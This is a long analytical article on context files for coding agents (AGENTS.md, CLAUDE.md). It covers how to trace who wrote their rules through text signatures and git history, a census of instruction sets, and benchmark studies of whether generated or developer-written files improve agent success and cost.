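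The reason for a pattern in the code matters when somebody wants to change it. If thirty modules use the old library because the team judged it the better one, that is a reason not to replace it. If they use it only because the first few did, a decision to switch should apply from the day the team makes it. "Use the old library for HTTP requests" fits both cases, so an agent in a later session can't tell whether the team chose the library deliberately. A more careful draft might read: "30 of 40 HTTP modules use the old library and 10 use the new one. No document says which to use in new modules. When editing a module, keep the library it has." This draft is longer, and it leaves open which library new modules should use, a question any team member could answer in a sentence.

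## Tracing who wrote an existing file and how it has changed

Someone who takes over the web shop's repository finds a context file with the rule "Use named exports, not default exports". The quickest way to learn where the rule came from is to ask whoever committed it. If that person has left or doesn't remember, the file's text and version history still provide some evidence.

Zarzycki ran several of the following checks on 5,998 instruction sets in his October 2026 census. An instruction set is the combined text of a repository's root AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, with duplicate text counted once.

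### Traces in the text

The first thing to look for is a generator signature, meaning wording typical of an init command's output. Claude Code's command opens the file with a fixed sentence introducing it as guidance for Claude Code when working in the repository. Codex's command leaves only a recognisable set of headings on the topics its prompt asks for. If a file has such a signature, somebody probably ran the command or copied a file from someone who did. The signature is weak evidence of who wrote any particular rule, because a developer may have kept the first sentence and rewritten everything below it. A missing signature is even weaker evidence, because a developer can remove Claude Code's by deleting one sentence, and Zarzycki lists no signature for any other tool.

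Some development tools also write a block of instructions into the context file. The development server of Next.js, a web framework, inserts one warning that the framework's interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data. Turborepo, Nx, Laravel Boost and the issue tracker beads insert similar blocks. Each tool puts markers around its block, so readers can tell which lines it supplied. The team's only decisions about those lines were to use the tool and leave the block in place. But if somebody later edited the text between the markers, the edit would look like the tool's own wording.

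Other passages come from other projects, and searching public code for a distinctive sentence will often reveal them. Zarzycki counted a paragraph as shared if it had at least 80 characters and appeared word for word in the files of at least three owners. One set of behavioural guidelines for coding agents appeared in 32 instruction sets. A match makes it unlikely that an agent inferred the paragraph from this repository's code, but it doesn't show who copied whom or whether the team thought carefully before adopting the text.

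### Traces in the version history

Many agents credit themselves in the commits they make. An agent may appear as the commit's author, or it may add itself as a co-author in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message that begins with "Co-authored-by:", as *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes. A search for these trailers should ignore case, because agents capitalize them differently. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that a manual check of 500 commits attributed to agents by such a search found all 500 attributions correct. Branch names can also help identify an agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists the prefix `claude/` as a trace of Claude Code.

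A trailer is therefore good evidence that an agent took part in a commit. It doesn't identify the lines the agent wrote, since the agent may have drafted the whole file or only committed text a person typed. A missing trailer is weak evidence that no agent was involved. A developer who runs `/init` and then commits the file by hand usually leaves none, tools differ in whether they add one by default, and 141 repositories in the census have instructions prohibiting crediting the agent.

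`git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line, with its author and date, but that commit may only have re-indented the line. `git log -S "named exports"` helps find the commit that introduced the rule on exports by listing every commit that added or removed that phrase. If the rule arrived with sixty other lines when the file was created, it was probably part of a draft, but if it was the only line added to the file, in a commit that also repaired a broken import, somebody probably added it in response to a problem.

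The history can be misleading. If somebody renamed CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md, the file will seem to date from the renaming unless the search follows renames. Many teams also squash a branch's commits into one when they merge it, which can combine an agent's draft and a colleague's corrections under a single name.

Once you know the date of a rule, you can compare it with the dates of the code. If most of the web shop's thirty modules are older than the rule on exports, an agent may have inferred the rule from them, but if most are newer, agents may have written them to follow it. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) describes a plan to recover the version of the context file present at each of thousands of commits. For a single commit, `git show` does the same.

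### AI-text detectors

A detector estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text, based only on the wording. Detectors are poorly suited to context files because commands, file paths and short imperatives are predictable whoever writes them, and a single rule is too short to judge. Even a fairly good detector would make many mistakes on whole files. If it flags 90% of generated files and 10% of handwritten ones, and a third of all files are generated, about 18% of the files it flags will be handwritten.

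A more basic problem is that whoever worded a rule may not have decided it. A developer may tell the agent that the team wants named exports and let it write the sentence, or may retype a rule that the agent guessed. Detector scores may still be useful for comparing large groups of files, and Gloaguen and colleagues report some for their benchmark, but the scores can't show whether to trust a particular line.

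### How often the traces appear

The census covers the traces in the text and the marks that agents leave on commits. Zarzycki calls a commit AI-marked if its message or author address contains a coding agent's trailer or signature.

| Trace | Instruction sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of an init command | 948 of 5,998 | 15.8% |
| Claude Code's opening sentence, word for word (included above) | 692 of 5,998 | 11.5% |
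| Codex's headings (included above) | 146 of 5,998 | 2.4% |
| Block inserted by a tool | 93 of 5,998 | 1.6% |
| Paragraph shared with at least two other owners | 205 of 5,998 | 3.4% |
| Any trace in the text | 1,166 of 5,998 | 19.4% |
| Created in an AI-marked commit | 1,054 of 5,942 | 17.7% |
| Any trace in the text, or created in an AI-marked commit | 1,967 of 5,942 | 33.1% |

The last two rows leave out 56 sets whose files have no history of their own.

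These shares mainly measure the use of Claude Code. Its init command is the only one with a fixed sentence to search for, and its commit trailers also account for most of what the other check finds. Among projects with a context file and at least one AI-marked commit in their latest hundred, 88.0% have a Claude marker. A file drafted by opencode or Cursor would most likely be counted as having no trace.

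The shares don't classify whole files either. One opening sentence is enough to put an instruction set in the first row, even if people wrote the other 800 words, and the 66.9% without any trace will include some generated files. Zarzycki warns that the traces don't establish authorship and that the signatures' false-positive rate is unknown. The signatures are also rarer in popular projects, falling from 17.1% of sets in the lowest tier of stars to 9.4% in the highest. Popular projects may use the init command less, or they may be more likely to delete the opening sentence.

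The two kinds of trace seldom occur together. Each appears in more than a thousand instruction sets, but by subtraction, at most 253 have both a trace in the text and an AI-marked creation. Running only one of the two checks will therefore miss most of what the other would find.

### Later edits and "Init Fossilization"

In the census, 82.4% of the file sets with an init signature were edited after creation, against 81.7% of the rest, so there is no sign that teams tend to leave generated drafts alone. Zarzycki didn't adjust these figures for the age of the files.

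Dos Santos and colleagues found "Init Fossilization", their name for a generated file that nobody reviews or updates, in 24 of 100 popular projects. However, they tested only whether the file had exactly one commit, not whether an init command had produced it. The test therefore also counts a handwritten file that never needed changing, or a generated one that a developer corrected carefully before committing. It misses an unreviewed generated file if someone later committed a typo fix.

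The researchers checked whether the 24 projects had gone inactive. All of them had commits after the file's creation, and two had more than 1,500. Inactivity therefore doesn't explain why the files never changed, but we still don't know who wrote them. The figure is best read as the share of files that had never changed by January 2026, when the researchers drew up the sample.

Other studies found a higher share. Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* that 77 of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed. In Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' larger sample, 33% to 41% of files had only one commit, depending on the agent they were written for. By October 2026, the census figure was 20.0% for AGENTS.md and 32.3% for CLAUDE.md. The studies cover different projects, and the later files had generally had more time to change.

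Someone can edit a file without reviewing the rest of it. A person who adds a line about deployment has no reason to reread the rule on exports, so the web shop's file could have twenty commits and still contain that rule as the agent first wrote it. The editor may also be an AI. In the census, 36.4% of instruction sets have an AI-marked edit after their creation.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read a random sample of 100 later commits and found that 92 changed the instructions. Of these, 66 added instructions, 32 corrected existing ones and only 19 deleted any, with some commits doing more than one of these. A correction shows that somebody read at least the line it changed.

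A second person rarely seems to edit or review these files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that the top author owns an average of 96% of an AGENTS.md file and 91% of a CLAUDE.md file. Only two of the several hundred pull requests that dos Santos and colleagues collected contained a discussion of problems in the file. Some errors also remain uncorrected. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites work by Treude and Baltes, who found references to outdated code in 23.0% of 356 repositories.

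### Why the files mostly grow

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens to individual instructions, tracking 247,694 of them through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file rose by 226% over its recorded history. Outside mass rewrites, a commit added a net 4.7 instructions. Among repositories with several versions, 64.3% gained instructions and 26.6% lost them.

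Of all instruction disappearances, 67.2% happened in commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. In the 52 files with a long enough record before and after such a rewrite, the median file grew by 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% after.

Individual deletions are concentrated in the first few commits after a line appears. In Chakrabarti's fitted model, the chance that someone deletes an instruction at the k-th later commit to the file is

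h(k) = 0.072 × e^(−0.222k)

The chance that an instruction is deleted, h(k), is about 5.8% at the next commit and 0.8% at the tenth. An instruction survives permanently only if no commit deletes it, so its chance of survival is the product of all the terms 1 − h(k), which is 74.5%. This calculation excludes mass rewrites.

Chakrabarti thinks the risk of deletion falls because people forget why a line is there and are then afraid to remove it. The person who added an instruction deletes it 1.33 times as often as other committers do, which supports this explanation. A rival explanation is that poor lines go early and useful ones remain. It fits the data much worse under his main method, but under a second method the two come fairly close (0.54 against 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect fit). For someone who inherits the file, a rule's age is slight evidence in its favour if useful lines outlast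 poor ones, but if people have forgotten the reason for the rule, its age doesn't indicate whether the team still wants it. Neither this study nor the one by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues tracks generated lines separately, so it is unknown whether an agent's guesses last longer than people's decisions.

Chakrabarti found phrases such as "because" or "so that" in only 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki's census found reasons far more often, probably because it used a language model, which recognises reasons that a keyword search misses.

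A repository's history sometimes shows why an instruction was added when the file doesn't. Chakrabarti tested this on context files from 11 real repositories. One model reconstructed the reasons for instructions from each repository's history and attached them as comments, and an agent then pruned the file. The agent removed 17.1% of the instructions when it had the comments and 6.0% when it didn't. Using 680 task-instruction pairs, two other models judged how well agents working from each version met the project's requirements. The satisfaction rate was 44.2% for the files pruned with comments and 37.6% for those pruned without.

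The original files scored 42.1%, and the versions left after the projects' own mass rewrites scored 37.5%. Deleting most of an inherited file may therefore remove rules that someone learned from past mistakes. Elsewhere in the data, 60% of the new instructions that restated a former one brought back something a mass rewrite had removed. The pruning test was small and was run only once. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning.

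## Whether generated files improve task success: the ETH Zurich test

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether generated context files help coding agents. They gave agents the same tasks with a generated file, with the project's own file and with no context file. On average, the generated files did not raise the success rate, but they increased the cost of the work by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other.

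### The agents and the tasks

The first set was SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from eleven popular Python projects. In each task, the agent reads a real issue, such as a bug report, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. These tasks are older than AGENTS.md, and the researchers ran them only with no file and with a generated file.

For the second set, the researchers built their own benchmark, CTXBENCH, with 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects. Developers had committed a context file to each project, so the researchers could test that file as a third condition, alongside a generated file and no file. According to InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* (2026), using little-known projects also reduces the risk that a model has partly memorised the code during training.

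The test used four pairs of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each pair generated its own context files, following the recommendations of the agent's developer. Each pair then attempted every task once per condition, for a total of 1,200 runs per condition on SWE-bench Lite and 552 on CTXBENCH.

On CTXBENCH, the researchers deleted the commit history and the links to the online repository so that agents couldn't find the real fix there. The agents had internet access and could still have looked it up on the web, but a manual check found no such case, and web access made up less than 1% of tool calls.

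### Building and checking CTXBENCH

Every CTXBENCH task started as a pull request that the project had already merged. The researchers had a coding agent do most of the preparation:

1. The agent screened pull requests for changes whose behaviour a test could check reliably.
2. It set up the project and wrote a script to run the existing tests. The setup counted as valid if most of them passed.
3. It turned the pull request and any linked issues into one task description, with steps to reproduce the problem. The description was not supposed to give away the solution, and a request for a new feature needed a precise specification.
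4. It wrote new tests, which had to fail on the old code and pass on the code with the project's real change.

The last requirement makes sure that the tests respond to the change, but a test can still be too strict. The researchers inspected all 138 tasks by hand and loosened the tests in 25 of them. In a task from the opshin project, for example, the original test required a particular error message when someone tried to evaluate a library. The edited version only checks that the attempt fails.

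They also rewrote SWE-bench descriptions in the same way to measure how much the model-written descriptions affected difficulty. Success rose by about 15 percentage points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. The researchers call CTXBENCH "slightly easier but fairer", although 15 points is quite a lot. A clearer description may also leave less for a context file to add, since the agent already has the steps to reproduce the bug.

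The comparison between developers' files and generated ones would mean little if the developers had also used an init command. The researchers therefore compared the lengths of the two groups and ran both through an open-source AI-text detector from Pangram. The developers' files tended to be shorter and were rated significantly less likely to be AI-written.

These differences make it unlikely that all 12 files were generated, but some could still contain generated passages. If they do, the gap between purely human-written files and generated ones might be larger than the one in the study.

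### Success rates

The table gives the average changes in success rate across the four agents, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file against no file | SWE-bench Lite | about −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Generated file against no file | CTXBENCH | about −2 | 0.37 |
| Developer-committed file against no file | CTXBENCH | +2.4 | 0.21 |
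| Developer-committed file against generated file | CTXBENCH | about +4.2 | 0.038 |

The 2-point drop on CTXBENCH amounts to about 11 fewer successes in 552 runs. Its p-value is 0.37, which means that if the files had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 37% of the time. On SWE-bench Lite, the drop is about six successes in 1,200.

These results don't prove that generated files are harmless. The p-values imply a margin of error of roughly four points either way for each CTXBENCH average, so the data are consistent with generated files lowering success by six points or raising it by two.

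Only the comparison between developers' files and generated files has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither kind of file differs significantly from no file, but one average is slightly above the no-file result and the other slightly below, so the two averages are further from each other than either is from the no-file result.

However, the researchers made three comparisons on the same 138 tasks, and a strict correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.017. The result is fairly good evidence that developers' files beat generated ones in this benchmark, but it could still be due to chance. The tasks also come from only 12 projects.

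The researchers put this gap at 7% in relative terms. For example, a rise in the success rate from 60% to 64.2% would be 4.2 percentage points, which is 7% of 60.

The averages don't show some of the variation between models. The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* reports that success was lower with a generated file in five of eight combinations of agent and benchmark. Eight coin tosses would give at least five heads about 36% of the time, so this count is also weak evidence of harm. The SWE-bench rates for two of the models, with the original and the rewritten descriptions, show how unstable the differences are.

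| Model | Task descriptions | No context file | Generated file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Original | 57.0% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Rewritten | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | Original | 30.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Rewritten | 46.9% | 44.9% |

Qwen3 did about 2 points better with generated files on the original descriptions and 2 points worse on the rewritten ones. The reversal might have a real cause, but differences this small can easily be noise. The researchers also found no single project in which context files had a significant effect.

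### What the extra cost amounts to

With Sonnet 4.5, the average cost of a task rose about 16%, from $1.15 without a context file to $1.33 with a generated one. That increase was somewhat smaller than the average across agents.

Failed tasks also cost money, so a lower success rate raises the cost per solved task. If 600 of the 1,000 tasks succeed without the file and 580 with it, in line with the average drop on CTXBENCH, the cost per solved task rises from $1.92 to $2.29, about 20%. If the drop in success is only noise, the cost per solved task rises by 16%, the same as the total cost.

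Developers' files also added 3.34 steps per task on average and raised costs by up to 19%, depending on the agent. At a starting cost of $1.15 per task, a 19% increase adds about $220 over 1,000 tasks. If the average gain of 2.4 percentage points is real, a team would solve 24 more of those tasks, at about $9 each. Most teams would probably accept that price, since a failed task usually takes up some of a developer's time.

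Some readers of the February version, which gave the gain as 4%, therefore thought that the researchers had understated their result. One reader quoted by InfoQ argued that good files must be invaluable in bigger projects if files of mixed quality already help by 4% in small ones. On Hacker News, one of the researchers replied that a consistent 4% would indeed be huge, but agreed with other readers that the statistical significance was unclear. Results also varied by model. With the developers' files, Sonnet 4.5 did over 2% worse, GPT-5.2 did 1 to 2% better, and Qwen3 benefited most.

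For a generated file, there is no measured gain to set against the cost, at least in projects that have documentation.

### What the agents did differently

Context files changed how the agents worked, even though success hardly changed. To check whether agents were ignoring the files, the researchers recorded the tool calls in each run and had a language model label the purpose of each shell command. With either kind of file, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, wrote more files, and did more quality checks, such as checking types and formatting.

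Agents used specific tools far more often when the context file named them. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For repository-specific tools, the averages were 2.5 and less than 0.05.

Part of this difference comes from the projects themselves, because if a project doesn't use uv, there is no reason for its file to mention uv or for agents to run it. But the researchers also compared the same tasks with and without a file, and the file increased agents' use of repository-specific tools. So the lack of improvement isn't due to agents ignoring the instructions.

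It seems to come at least partly from the kind of instructions the agents followed. If the web shop's file has the line "Run `pnpm test` before every commit", an agent that corrects one price label will run the whole test suite. That adds a step and puts a page of output in the context window, even though the correction was already right. Running the tests is sensible and sometimes catches a mistake, but in most tasks it only adds cost.

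The two GPT models also produced more reasoning tokens, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

| File and tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file, SWE-bench Lite | +22% | +14% |
| Generated file, CTXBENCH | +14% | +10% |
| Developer-committed file, CTXBENCH | +20% | +2% |

These models reason for longer on tasks that they treat as harder, and the researchers conclude that the additional instructions make the tasks harder. That is plausible, but more reasoning didn't always go with worse results. On CTXBENCH, GPT-5.2 reasoned more with the developers' files than with the generated ones, yet it did slightly better with the developers' files than with none. A model also has more occasions to reason in a run with more steps, however hard the task is.

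Context files made no meaningful difference to how many steps agents took to reach a relevant file, even though most context files contained an overview of the repository. The researchers counted the steps before an agent first opened or edited a file that the project's real fix had changed, leaving out the 3% of runs in which it never did.

GPT-5.1 Mini took longer with a context file. It ran several commands to find the file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put the text in its context. It didn't do this when there was no context file. This is a quirk of one small model, but it shows that an agent may still look for and read a file that was loaded automatically.

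### Why a generated file adds so little

The researchers' main explanation is that generated files are redundant. The agent drafts the file from the README, the documentation and the code, which an agent in a later session can read for itself. A developer is more likely to include something that isn't written down anywhere else.

To test this, they generated the context files as before, then deleted all other Markdown files, the example code and the `docs` folder before the agents started the tasks. They left out Claude Code because of its cost. The generated files now improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

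The result fits the redundancy explanation well, since a summary of the README helps mainly when the README itself is missing. The developers' files probably did worse than the generated ones because developers had written them for repositories that still had their documentation.

The researchers suggest that this may explain why some developers report better results after adding a context file, since less popular repositories often have little documentation. Kearns (2026) repeats the suggestion in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*. In *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, Osmani (2026) makes an exception only for repositories with no documentation.

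I think this goes further than the test supports. The agent that drafted the file could read the documentation, which the researchers deleted afterwards. In a project that never had documentation, the drafting agent would have only the code, which later agents could read too. The draft might still save them some reading, but it couldn't pass on anything from documentation. The test is closer to a case where documentation exists but the working agent can't read it, for instance because it is on an internal wiki that a developer opens to the agent only for the init run.

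The researchers also tested whether a stronger model would write better files by giving every agent files written by GPT-5.2 in Codex. Compared with the agents' own files, these improved success by 2% on average on SWE-bench Lite and reduced it by 3% on CTXBENCH. If weak drafting models had been the main problem, the stronger model's files should have helped on both benchmarks.

Changing the init prompt didn't help consistently either. The researchers generated files with both the Codex and Claude Code prompts and gave them to all the agents. Claude Code did better with files from the Codex prompt. The two GPT models did better with those files on SWE-bench Lite but worse on CTXBENCH. So an agent doesn't necessarily work best with its own developer's prompt.

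Readers on Hacker News raised a related objection, that the study had tested bad prompts and a better one might work. A researcher from the study replied that they had also tried methods in which agents build up a "memory" automatically, and that these were useless too. He gave no figures for those experiments, which weren't in the paper at that point. The objection still has some merit, because all the prompts in the study have the agent work from the repository. A draft based on questions to the developers, as in Claude Code's interactive `/init`, could contain information that isn't in the repository.

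Osmani concludes that developers should delete every line that gives information an agent could find by reading the code. The deletion test makes this advice reasonable, but it compared whole files, so it can't be used to identify which lines were responsible for the result. A line may still be worth keeping if the agent could find the information but usually doesn't look for it.

### The February version and the revision

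Many people know the study from its first version of February 2026, which made a stronger claim. In that version's abstract, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that context files "tend to reduce task success rates". They later revised the abstract to say that context files do not generally improve those rates. The ICLR machine-learning conference still has one listing with the older claim, along with another in which they report "no improvement". On their laboratory's website, they still write that context files "generally reduce" success.

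The measurements seem to have changed much less than the wording. Coverage of the February version reports that the success rate fell 3% with generated files and rose 4% with developers' files. If the success rate without a file is about 60%, these changes match the revised figures of roughly 2 points down and 2.4 points up. The revision makes clear that neither change is statistically significant. Kearns summarises the results this way in August.

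Mixing relative changes and percentage points has caused some confusion. The Decoder, for example, reported that developers' files raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points, which overstates the gain by more than half.

Generated files increased inference cost, the cost of running the model, by over 20%. The abstracts mention success in the same sentence, so it is easy to misread that figure as a drop in success. The measured drop in success is a tenth of that on CTXBENCH and smaller still on SWE-bench Lite.

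The February version strongly influenced the advice that developers gave each other. Within weeks, Osmani published a post saying that generated files "hurt agent performance" and quoting a developer who says he has a study to prove that people should delete their CLAUDE.md. The revised figures still support the argument about cost, but they don't prove that generated files lower success. There is even less support for deleting a file that the team wrote by hand, because the average success rate was higher with developers' files than with no file.

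The researchers' advice has also shifted a little since February, when they recommended that human-written files describe only minimal requirements. In the revised abstract, they call context files useful for specifying non-standard coding practices and ask for rigorous evaluation before anyone uses them to improve performance.

### What the test leaves open

All the tasks are in Python. The researchers note that models have seen a lot of Python in training and may already know the usual tools, which leaves less for a context file to explain. A generated file might be more useful in a project with a rare language or an unusual build system, but the agent drafting the file would also be less familiar with that language.

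The test used models from late 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. Osmani reports that developers need less in their context files as models get better at navigating a codebase. If so, generated files that mostly repeat what is in the repository should help even less today. Newer models may also write better files, although giving every agent files written by GPT-5.2 did not consistently improve results.

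Osmani also notes that the researchers tested freshly generated files, whereas many real ones are months old and partly out of date. He expects the outdated files to do much worse. That seems likely, but the study has no data on it.

Another limitation is that each agent attempted each task only once per condition. An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next with the same context. Griffiths (2026) ran into this problem in a small test of cost and speed on a single project, reported in *Measuring AGENTS.md*. She first compared one run per condition, and the run with the file was 44% slower and 41% more expensive. When she repeated the comparison with five runs per condition, the median run with the file was faster and cheaper. Gloaguen and colleagues average over hundreds of runs, which evens out much of this noise, but small differences between individual models are still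 hard to interpret.

For a team with its own conventions, the most important limitation is that the score doesn't measure whether the code is secure, efficient or written the way the team wants. In a Hacker News discussion with Gloaguen and colleagues, a developer who has several agents working on one codebase objected that this misses the purpose of his AGENTS.md, which records things like the patterns his team settled on after long debates. Without the file, he wrote, the agent's code passes the tests but violates every convention.

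CTXBENCH is designed to ignore such differences. The agent that writes its tests is prompted not to check incidental choices, such as variable and function names, unless the task description requires them. This is fair to agents that solve the problem in their own way, but it also means that a context file could make every change fit the team's style without increasing the number of tasks solved.

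The score would also not reflect the damage from a wrong guess. If a generated rule leads an agent to use the old HTTP library while the team is moving to a new one, the module will still pass its tests and count as a success, even though someone will have to convert it later.

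## Other tests, and why their results differ

Almost no one besides Gloaguen and colleagues has tested unedited files from an init command. Most other researchers used files that projects had already committed, and they measured different things, such as speed, passing tests or merged pull requests. Their main results range from no effect to an almost doubled pass rate.

### Correctness with two agents

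The test most like ETH Zurich's is in Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026). Khatri chose three Python projects: the package manager pdm, the cloud library firebase-admin-python, and the compiler opshin, which is also in CTXBENCH. Their AGENTS.md files are 248 to 1,236 words long. He rated the files good or excellent on his own scale but didn't check who had written them.

The tasks came from merged pull requests. The agent received the description and was scored on the pull request's tests, which it couldn't see. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent attempted its tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 288 scored runs.

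| Condition | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Wiki pages to open on demand | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

The largest difference is three runs out of 51. Khatri puts any effect on correctness below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. A test of this size would not detect a gain of two or three points, like the average for files written by developers in the ETH Zurich study.

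The wiki is the closest thing in this study to a generated file. For opshin, it contained only the text of AGENTS.md. For pdm and firebase-admin-python, it was an automatically generated description of the repository, about 10 and 18 times as long as the context file. The extra material didn't raise the pass rate. However, the agents saw the pages only if they chose to open them, so the result is weaker evidence about generated text that the harness loads automatically.

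Khatri then looked at failures that came close to success, where the agent's code failed between one and four of the hidden tests. He describes four tasks:

- In one opshin task, the agent built a whole compiler optimisation but introduced a bug.
- In another, it knew from the code which rule to enforce but connected the check wrongly.
- A third opshin task needed difficult reasoning about types.
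- In the firebase task, the agent was supposed to refresh login tokens proactively, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure.

He concludes that the agents lacked skill and that knowledge of the repository wouldn't have helped. That conclusion fits the three opshin tasks well. The firebase task is more debatable, because with a rule such as "refresh tokens before they expire", the agent would have known which design to use. But presumably nobody had a reason to write that rule before this pull request, and an init command couldn't have derived it from code that didn't yet work that way.

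Khatri reran the firebase task and one opshin task, 36 runs in all, to see whether the real context file could turn a near miss into a pass. It never did. Claude Code solved the firebase task in two of three attempts without a file, one with AGENTS.md and none with the wiki, but three attempts are too few to show harm.

### Speed and token use

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents finished faster with a context file. The study tested Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, with and without each project's AGENTS.md file on 124 tasks based on merged pull requests from 10 repositories.

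| Measure | Median without file | Median with file | Change in median | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 98.6 s | 70.3 s | −28.6% | −20.3% |
| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% | −20.1% |
| Input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3.4% | −9.7% |

Only the differences in runtime and output tokens are statistically significant. Output tokens, the text that the model produces, made up about 2% of the tokens in these runs, although each one usually costs more than an input token. Lulla and colleagues reported a 20% drop in mean output tokens and did not report costs in dollars, but *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites the result as a 20% reduction in generation costs.

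They also didn't test whether the code was correct. They compared 50 of the agents' results with the real pull requests by hand, but only to check that the agents had made non-trivial changes that fitted the task. Some of the faster runs may therefore have produced worse code.

The sample favours fairly complete files and small tasks. Of 89 repositories with a single AGENTS.md at the root, the researchers kept the 26 whose files covered conventions, architecture and a project description, then drew 10 at random. No pull request changed more than 100 lines or five files. They did not examine who had written the context files.

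These savings are hard to reconcile with the ETH Zurich results, in which developers' files raised costs and made GPT-5.2 in Codex reason for longer. Reasoning normally counts as output, so the two groups found opposite effects with closely related models. Khatri suggests that the efficiency gain comes from the mechanics of adding text to the prompt, since larger prompts use more tokens, but that could only explain a higher cost.

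His own data contain a better clue. The AGENTS.md in opshin warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the same text as a wiki page. The average run took 2,689 seconds without the warning and 2,030 to 2,070 seconds with it.

This is weak evidence, because it comes from at most five tasks, Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, and Codex showed no such effect. He also calls the effect dose-dependent, although both conditions supplied the same text. But the mechanism is plausible, since an agent that hasn't been warned that the tests are slow may find out only by waiting for them.

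On firebase-admin-python, where the tests are fast, runs with context took 82 seconds longer. A context file can apparently make the same agent faster in one project and slower in another. One line that prevents a 20-minute command can save more time than the rest of the file adds, whereas the web shop's "Run `pnpm test` before every commit" adds a command to every run. A study's average would then depend on which kind of line is more common in its files. This might explain why the two groups disagree, but nobody seems to have sorted their files this way to check.

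An init draft is more likely to add commands than to contain warnings about them. The drafting agent isn't told to run the tests, so it won't learn how long they take unless that is documented.

### Information the model doesn't have

The largest reported gain comes from Vercel, the company behind Next.js. Its *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* tested agents on programming interfaces from Next.js 16, because models' training data about a framework goes out of date. The pass rate rose from 53% without any documentation to 100% with an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md.

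Vercel also tried supplying the documentation as a skill, which the agent has to decide to open. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, the agent didn't open it in 56% of cases, and the pass rate stayed at 53%. Explicit instructions to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79%, but the results depended on the wording. When told that it *must* invoke the skill, the agent overlooked the project's context. It did better when told to explore the project first.

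The index was compressed from 40 KB to 8 KB without lowering the pass rate. It lists where the agent can find the documentation on each topic. A command detects the project's installed version of Next.js and inserts the matching index. A program generates this text from the vendor's documentation, so no agent has to guess what the team wants.

An init command instead works from the repository and what the model already knows. Suppose the web shop has just moved to Next.js 16. The draft would probably include Next.js, which is listed in `package.json`, and the location of the pages. But it probably wouldn't mention that a function has changed since the model's training, because the agent writing the draft has the same outdated knowledge as the agents that will read it.

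The Next.js development server inserts a block into AGENTS.md that serves the same purpose as Vercel's index. The block tells the agent to read the relevant guide in `node_modules/next/dist/docs/` before writing any code. Those guides come with the installed version of Next.js, so they should stay correct after an upgrade. If someone deletes the block, the server adds it again.

Vercel has an interest in the result, and it built the test around features that models were likely to get wrong. The 47-point jump therefore shows how much a context file can help when success depends on information the model lacks. Most projects should not expect a gain that large. The gain should also shrink once new models are trained on plenty of Next.js 16 code, and return when the next version changes the framework again. The most recent model named in these studies is GPT-5.5, in Khatri's July test, so they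 don't show how much newer models still gain.

### Random rules and curated rules

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that random rules helped an agent as much as carefully chosen ones. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real GitHub issues. To save money, they kept only the 58 tasks that the agent had solved once or twice in three attempts without rules. They then varied only the contents of CLAUDE.md.

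| Contents of CLAUDE.md | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Best-practice rules chosen by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Three random rule files from the community | 63.8% |
| Popular community rules | 60.3% |
| Rules for the wrong field, such as web interfaces | 58.6% |
| Rules for the right field | 56.9% |
| Popular rules with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Community CLAUDE.md files in their original format | 56.9% |

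Zhang and colleagues think that having any instructions at all makes the agent more careful. No single rule set differs significantly from having no rules, so they rely on all seven having scored higher. If each comparison were a separate coin toss, all seven would come out higher about 0.8% of the time. But all seven are compared with the same run without rules, and if that run scored low by chance, every rule set will look good.

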